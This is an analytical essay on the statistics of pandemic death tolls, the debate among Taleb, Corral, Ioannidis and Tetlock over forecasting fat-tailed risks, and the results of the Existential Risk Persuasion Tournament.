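The evidence that real pandemics are fat-tailed comes from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020). Cirillo and Taleb listed 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, drawn mostly from Wikipedia, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which they entered at 133,500 deaths. The median epidemic killed 76,000 people and the average one 4.9 million. The Black Death, at 137.5 million, accounts for almost two-fifths of all the deaths in the list.

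They analysed the list with extreme value theory, which uses the extremes in the data to estimate how the largest events behave. For a wide class of distributions, the part above a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, so a statistician can fit the tail without knowing the shape of the rest. Cirillo and Taleb set the threshold at about 200,000 deaths, which left 25 epidemics, and estimated 1/α at 1.62, or α at about 0.62.

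Taken literally, an α below 1 means that the average pandemic kills infinitely many people, which is impossible because a disease cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. They take the world population of 7.7 billion as a cap H and convert each death toll y into

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)),

where L is the lower bound. Tolls far below the cap hardly change, so the Black Death moves from 137.5 million to about 138.7 million. Tolls close to the cap stretch towards infinity. They fit the tail to the stretched numbers, which have no upper limit, and then convert the result back into deaths. The infinite mean belongs only to the stretched numbers. For actual deaths in epidemics above the threshold they report a mean of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million if one simply averages the recorded tolls.

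Taleb and colleagues' statement that variables with α of 1 or less are "simply not forecastable" is too strong for deaths, which have a finite mean. In practice, though, the average would settle far too slowly to be useful. The mean they recover also depends on a part of the curve where there are no data. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, points out that this mean changes with where the cap is set and how sharply the tail bends near it.

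The estimate of α is also uncertain. The standard error of 1/α is 0.52, and the estimate is only slightly more than one standard error above 1, the value below which the mean of the stretched numbers is finite. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that the mean might turn out to be finite with more data, but they say the variance would still be infinite. The variance would be finite only if 1/α were below 0.5, which is more than two standard errors below the estimate. So if the tail is a power law at all, the data are stronger evidence that averages are unreliable than that α is below 1.

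### Missing epidemics

Ioannidis and colleagues object that the list has "astounding selection bias", because people remember the worst outbreaks and forget the rest. They write in the June draft that tens of millions of outbreaks must have killed a couple of people each, and that thousands may have killed more than 1,000 each without entering the historical record. The list contains no epidemic that began in sub-Saharan Africa before HIV/AIDS, which it dates from 1920. Ioannidis and colleagues also mention a coronavirus called OC43 that may have killed over a million people around 1890, but this is a poor example of a forgotten epidemic because the list already includes a million deaths from the Russian flu of 1889–90, which was probably the same event.

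Taleb and colleagues reply that small outbreaks do not matter because extreme value theory is designed to study extremes. They are right as far as α is concerned, because adding a million outbreaks with two deaths each would not change the distribution above 200,000 deaths.

Counting small outbreaks does affect the estimated chance that a new one will kill at least a million people. Of the 72 listed epidemics, 18 (25%) killed that many. If 1,800 outbreaks had really passed 1,000 deaths, the share would be 1%. This difference could decide how drastic the first response to a newly detected virus should be. It mattered less for COVID-19 by June 2020, when the disease had already killed hundreds of thousands of people.

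Large epidemics missing from the data are a more serious problem, because they belong in the tail. Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of gaps by removing between one and seven epidemics at random, 10,000 times. They also randomly varied every death toll by up to 20%. In the later paper, Taleb and colleagues drew nine random samples of 30 epidemics. The estimates of α stayed below 1.

However, Corral objects that these tests can only reuse recorded epidemics. If historians noted nearly every plague that killed ten million people but overlooked many that killed 300,000, every random sample would have the same gap, and the tail would look fatter than it is. As reasons to think the list has such gaps, Corral notes that it includes only one epidemic starting between 736 and 1484, the Black Death, and omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people.

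Those ten may all fall below the 200,000 threshold, so they show that the list is incomplete but not that α is wrong. Corral also repeated the analysis using only the years 1485 to 2000, which have a more even record and exclude the Black Death. Corral's method gave an α of 0.33 for those years and 0.34 for the full list. This suggests that the Black Death has little influence on the estimate, although the shorter list may have the same kind of gaps.

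### Power law or lognormal?

Corral's main result is that the 72 epidemics do not show whether the tail is a power law. A lognormal distribution fits the whole list well. A power law fits acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths, and for the 21 largest epidemics it fits as well as the lognormal. When Corral includes smaller epidemics, the lognormal fits significantly better.

The power law fits the largest epidemics well, and those are the ones Cirillo and Taleb care about, but lognormal data can produce the same fit. Corral generated artificial lists of 72 epidemics from a lognormal distribution, and these also looked like a power law at the top, on average for the 23 largest events. They passed Cirillo and Taleb's graphical tests too. One of those tests tracks the largest death toll as a share of the running total, which should shrink towards zero if the mean is finite. The share did not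 reach zero in the real data. It did not do so in the lognormal lists either, even though a lognormal distribution has a finite mean, because 72 events are too few.

A power law should also give roughly the same α whatever minimum death toll is used to estimate it. Corral finds that α rises from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and passes 1 at the highest thresholds. A lognormal distribution would produce such a rise. Few epidemics remain at the highest thresholds, so the last estimates are rough, but the rise is hard to reconcile with the claim by Taleb and colleagues that tail parameters become apparent quickly.

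Corral also argues that the usual way of estimating α assumes a fat tail and so cannot provide evidence for one. This objection applies to one of Cirillo and Taleb's graphs, but less to their main estimate, because a generalized Pareto curve can also describe thinner tails. Even so, in a sample of 25, a wide lognormal distribution could easily be mistaken for a fat-tailed one.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, offer more support for a power law. They compiled a separate list of epidemics since 1600 and found a power-law tail with an exponent equivalent to an α of 0.71. But they studied intensity, which they define as deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic. A slow epidemic and a fast one with the same death toll have different intensities, so the result does not settle how total deaths are distributed.

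Corral accepts that there is also a plausible theoretical case for a power law. In a simple model, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the epidemic dies out early, and if R is above 1, it may grow without limit. When R is exactly 1, the final size follows a power law with α = 1/2. Large epidemics frighten people into taking precautions, which pushes R down towards 1, so the precautions themselves might produce the fat tail. Corral calls this account highly idealised and does not think it makes up for the weak historical evidence.

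The choice between the two distributions matters less for policy than one might expect, because even the lognormal gives governments reason to be very worried. Corral calculated the expected death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The average of the historical cases is about 21 million, the fitted lognormal gives about 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 gives infinity.

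### Whole distributions instead of single numbers

Ioannidis and colleagues accept that pandemics are extremely fat-tailed, and compare them to mining profits, but they do not accept that this rules out forecasting. They recommend Bayesian models, which start from what scientists already believe and revise it as data come in. The resulting predictive distribution can include fat tails and combine case counts with expert opinion and records of earlier outbreaks. They point out that even when a distribution has no mean, one can still calculate the chance that deaths will fall between two limits.

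This is a good answer to the narrow complaint about point forecasts. Their criticism of the Pareto distribution is less convincing. They suspect that it fits no better than a gamma distribution applied to the logarithm of deaths. The tail of a gamma distribution falls exponentially, apart from a slowly changing factor, so by the same reasoning as in the growth example, a quantity whose logarithm follows a gamma distribution also has a fat tail. Their alternative would therefore not refute Taleb's main claim.

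In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Gelman agreed with Taleb that forecasts should be judged as distributions, a point he thought Ioannidis and colleagues had missed. His example was the columnist John Fund, who had attacked the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson for badly overestimating earlier epidemics. Fund had treated the upper limits of Ferguson's ranges as predictions, though upper limits are supposed to be too high most of the time. Gelman also thought it unfair to treat the flaws of the IHME model as typical of serious epidemic modelling. He defended the Imperial College models as imperfect but transparent, and disclosed that he had worked with the first author of one of the Imperial College papers.

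Taleb and colleagues objected that past observations leave out the largest events. They also replied to Gelman that a small error in a probability can mean a large error in expected deaths, because probabilities only range from 0 to 1 but losses have no such limit. They propose estimating the tail exponent α and extrapolating from it.

The objection about past observations is fair against forecasters who merely tabulate them, but weaker against a Bayesian model, which can also assign probabilities to events larger than any on record. Cirillo and Taleb's own fitted curve is a distributional forecast of this kind, and both it and a Bayesian forecast would depend on a tail shape that data from 72 epidemics cannot determine. Distributional forecasts can also understate uncertainty. The COVID-19 case forecasts that Lopez and colleagues examined were distributional, but their intervals were much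 too narrow when cases were rising.

Ioannidis and colleagues expect the law of large numbers to help once data are plentiful, whereas Taleb and colleagues hold that the tail stays as fat as before. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* models yearly influenza death rates with fat-tailed distributions whose tails become thinner in the years after a pandemic. The thinning is an assumption of the model, so it does not refute Taleb, but it shows that one can accept fat tails without assuming that they stay equally fat.

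### The next pandemic and the next month

The two sides are often predicting different things. Cirillo and Taleb's data consist of 72 totals, one per epidemic, from diseases as unlike as plague and polio. They bear on how bad the next pandemic might be when nobody knows what will cause it. Ioannidis and colleagues write mostly about an epidemic already under way. They report, for example, that daily deaths in New York behave randomly but not chaotically. That finding, from one wave in one state, cannot establish the range of possible pandemics, and the 72 totals cannot show that next week's deaths in New York are unpredictable.

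In the growth model, whether the multiplier has a finite mean depends on the time span. Suppose the average daily growth rate follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. Over a week, total growth has a mean of 0.35, so α is 1/0.35, or about 2.9, and the multiplier has a finite mean and variance. Over 30 days, total growth has a mean of 1.5 and α falls to about 0.67, so the multiplier has no finite mean. Real epidemics are less extreme because people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect.

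The real disagreement is over forecasting the final toll of a known pandemic from its early weeks. Corral's figures of 21 million, 109 million and infinity are based on no information about COVID-19 except that it had killed a million people. Scientists soon knew much more. If everyone alive caught a virus that killed 1% of those infected, about 77 million people would die, far fewer than the billions that a tail fitted to historical data allows. Ioannidis and colleagues are therefore right that data can rule out part of the tail, at least until the virus mutates. Even with a known fatality rate, however, the toll depended on how many people would be infected, and so on growth rates that nobody could predict months ahead.

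## Forecasting tournaments and the probability of rare catastrophes

Tetlock's superforecasters are the top scorers in forecasting tournaments about events that will soon be settled. Their judgement might help make up for the shortage of historical data, since a person can weigh news, precedent and expert opinion together. Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a masquerade and objected that using sports-like tournaments, instead of extreme value theory, to assess extreme risks "violates elementary probability theory".

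Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), replied that they had never tried to measure extreme risks. Their research grew out of tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored to improve its analysts' judgement. The organisers wanted questions that were hard but not hopeless, so they asked about events that experts thought 10% to 90% likely, such as a collapse of the Assad regime in 2013.

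The tournaments used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the average scores of Tetlock's group were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. The competitors included rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

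That is strong evidence of skill on questions of this kind. *The Black Swan* praised an earlier Tetlock tournament, which also used Brier scores, for showing how badly political experts judged their own certainty. Tetlock and colleagues fairly ask why the same method cannot show that other people judge well. But *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a self-selected group, and that real problems are rarely as well defined as tournament questions.

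Mistakes about rare events barely affect Brier scores. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but on average will score only 0.00008 worse than someone who gives the right probability. Saying 60% when the right answer is 50% worsens the average score by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for rare events, because it heavily penalizes anyone who gave a tiny probability to something that then happened. Even so, testing a forecast of 0.1% a year could take thousands of years.

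In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) cite both sides when they warn against relying on automated forecasts for tail risks. They quote a 2013 paper in which Taleb and Tetlock wrote that nobody knew how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1%. They also worry that leaders would take a 3% forecast to mean that the event will not happen.

### Accuracy and false alarms

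Tetlock and colleagues argue that their work and Taleb's are complementary. They explain why using signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell real threats from false ones separately from how readily that person raises the alarm. In this model, an analyst scores every possible threat by how alarming it looks, and the scores follow a bell curve. Tetlock and colleagues assume that, on average, superforecasters score real threats one standard deviation higher than false ones, and ordinary forecasters half a standard deviation higher. Both values are rough approximations based on the earlier tournaments.

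An official who acts on every threat that looks at least as alarming as the average real one will catch 50% of real threats. The official will also act on 16% of false threats when relying on superforecasters, and 31% when relying on ordinary forecasters. Lowering the threshold would catch more real threats but cause more false alarms. Forecasters can ease this trade-off, but somebody else has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Tetlock and colleagues see Taleb's argument as a case for accepting a great many false alarms.

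Their own figures suggest that accuracy is worth less to someone that cautious. To catch 99% of real threats, the official would have to respond to 90% of the false ones when using superforecasters and 96% when using ordinary forecasters. False alarms are a bigger problem when real threats are rare. If only one suspected threat in 1,000 is real, catching half of the real ones means about 320 false alarms for each real threat using superforecasters, and about 620 using ordinary forecasters. Halving the false alarms is valuable if the response is a few phone calls, but no government could impose a lockdown 320 times. The curves are also hypothetical, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that this measure of accuracy becomes unstable for fat-tailed risks.

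Their argument that precaution depends on tacit probabilities is stronger. To set aside frivolous claims about risk, as Taleb and colleagues want to, someone has to judge how likely each claim is. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Ioannidis and colleagues had pointed to the same problem by asking which centile of the distribution a government should prepare for. Taleb's answer, to act only on systemic risks that multiply, excludes car crashes but does not help an official decide which new virus justifies closing the borders.

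Tetlock and colleagues also admit a large gap in their own work, because nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work for extreme risks. They see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but say neither side knows how quickly it shrinks.

### Probability and expected loss

*The Probability Conflation*, the 2023 reply by Taleb and colleagues, skips most of the points above and focuses on the difference between the probability of exceeding a threshold and the expected loss beyond it.

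Let X be the number of deaths and K a threshold. The exceedance probability P_K is the chance that X is greater than K. The expected loss G_K is the average number of deaths from events above K, with smaller events counted as zero. The two are related by

G_K = K·P_K + ∫ P_x dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first term treats every event above the threshold as if it killed exactly K people. The integral adds the deaths beyond K. For a Pareto tail, P_x = P_K·(K/x)^α, and if the tail exponent α is above 1 the integral equals K·P_K/(α − 1). Adding the two terms gives

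G_K = K·P_K·α/(α − 1).

If there is a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 10,000 expected deaths, but the true figure also depends on how likely much higher death tolls are.

| α | Multiplier α/(α − 1) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 20,000 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 110,000 |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

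Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, had already proved that for thin-tailed quantities the multiplier approaches 1 as the threshold rises, so the shortcut causes little error there. The multiplier for pandemics is finite because the number of people who can die is limited, but Cirillo and Taleb's mean of 20.1 million deaths for pandemics above their threshold of roughly 200,000 still implies a multiplier of about 100.

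The probability and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. If the chance of a million deaths falls from 2% to 1% while α falls from 3 to 1.1, expected deaths rise from 30,000 to 110,000. Taleb's 2020 paper illustrates this with a trader who predicts that the market will probably rise and bets that it will fall. The trader is consistent, because a 70% chance of a 1% gain and a 30% chance of a 10% loss average out to a loss of 2.3%.

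The 2023 reply adds a result about converting a probability into the size of the event it corresponds to. Under a Pareto tail, a tenfold error in the probability changes the size by a factor of about 2.2 if α is 3, but by about 41 if α is 0.62, the estimate for pandemics. Taleb and colleagues show that the average size can be infinite even when the error in the probability is small, depending on how the forecaster's uncertainty is distributed. They describe this uncertainty with a beta distribution, whose parameter *a* is smaller when more of the weight lies near zero. The average is finite only if α is greater than 1/*a*. For an α of 0.62, it is infinite if *a* is 1 but finite if *a* is 2.

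Taleb and colleagues have therefore proved that a good exceedance probability is not enough to estimate expected loss, and that skill at estimating one is not evidence of skill at estimating the other. They have not shown that better probabilities are useless for decisions. For a given tail, the expected loss G_K is proportional to the exceedance probability P_K. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if early warnings had raised the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Expected deaths would also have risen tenfold, unless the warnings changed the shape of the tail.

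Forecasters can also estimate the tail by giving probabilities for several thresholds. If they think there is a 10% chance of more than a million deaths and a 2.4% chance of more than ten million, the implied α is about 0.62. Taleb objected in 2020 that matching an open-ended loss would take an infinite series of bets on such thresholds. That is a serious problem for a trader who wants a perfect hedge, but less of one for a health ministry, because deaths cannot exceed the population. However, nobody can check the forecasters' accuracy at the highest thresholds.

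Taleb and colleagues also reasonably ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% has ever helped anyone. Tetlock and colleagues had not given an example of a decision that better forecasts improved. The exchange then becomes petty. Tetlock's group had challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategy. Taleb and colleagues answer that one track record proves nothing, but then request the same sort of evidence by asking why superforecasters are not rich.

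### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's group had announced in its paper that it would test forecasters on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and invited extreme value theorists to take part. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) set out the plan in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Because waiting until 2100 to score forecasts is impractical, they proposed "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, which organisers can score within days. They hoped participants would work out the right answer as the best way to predict what careful people would say. However, the method does not penalise mistakes that everyone shares.

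The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, and the merged groups debated again and revised their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

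The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), those for AI from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and those for pathogens from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

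| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

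Taleb's formula is a weaker objection to these forecasts than to forecasts of ordinary pandemics. A catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity can be at most ten times worse than the threshold, so the expected number of deaths among people then alive is between one and ten times K·P_K. The extinction forecasts add information about the tail. On engineered pathogens, the two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about four for catastrophe and about a hundred for extinction, so they disagree most about how bad the worst cases could be. That comparison is shaky because only seven biorisk experts answered. The organisers also asked those questions in a separate survey without discussion, because they feared that participants would give dangerous people ideas.

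The main tournament included a question about a milder pandemic, asking for the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. For natural pathogens, superforecasters said 3.63% and biorisk experts 8.14%. Several teams calculated that the historical rate implied 20–24% by 2100, but most forecasters went well below that because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. Ioannidis recommends using current knowledge in this way to lower tail probabilities estimated from history, while Taleb distrusts the practice.

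Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the tournament's report in the IJF, that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of debate, despite payments for persuasive arguments. Williams's survey figures suggest that the gap over extinction from engineered pathogens grew. Superforecasters' final estimates were about a tenth of their initial ones, while the experts' estimates rose slightly, although half of the biorisk experts had dropped out by then.

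Karger and colleagues argue that people who weighed evidence impartially would have converged more. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Some participants who commented on the institute's announcement instead blamed the format, in which mostly anonymous people debated slowly in writing.

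Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a representative sample of informed opinion. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% compared with 19%).

A more basic reason to doubt very small probabilities is that they can depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were used to thinking about probability or already had views on the subject. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would be as large as the gap between the two groups on most of these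 questions.

### Short-run accuracy and century-long risks

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had put the chance of that at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

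The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Most COVID-19 models similarly failed to beat naive baselines in some evaluations. Taking the median of all the forecasters' predictions improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the rule that continued the trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits simple rules.

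The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones. However, participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, were less worried about every risk. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters did best on this measure by predicting one another, which they may do well because they are a small group who often talk.

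Surviving the next few years will provide almost no direct evidence about whose forecasts of catastrophe were better. The median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median expert put it at 0.35%. These forecasts imply a 99.99% and a 99.65% chance of no catastrophe, so that outcome would shift the odds between the two views by about a third of one percent.

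Short-run questions are more informative about the steps in an argument. Someone who thinks AI is safe because it will advance slowly should worry after failing to predict the Olympiad result. But the speed of progress explains only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants re-estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap systems able to replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' original median.

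The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people to try to find questions that would settle more of the dispute. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. Forecasters can also be asked about smaller disasters under stated conditions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. That fivefold rise could inform a decision about safeguards even without an estimate of how far deaths might exceed 100,000.

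Forecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

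Both groups also expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts more. Some of their other forecasts were already close to being met. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a system that could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes.
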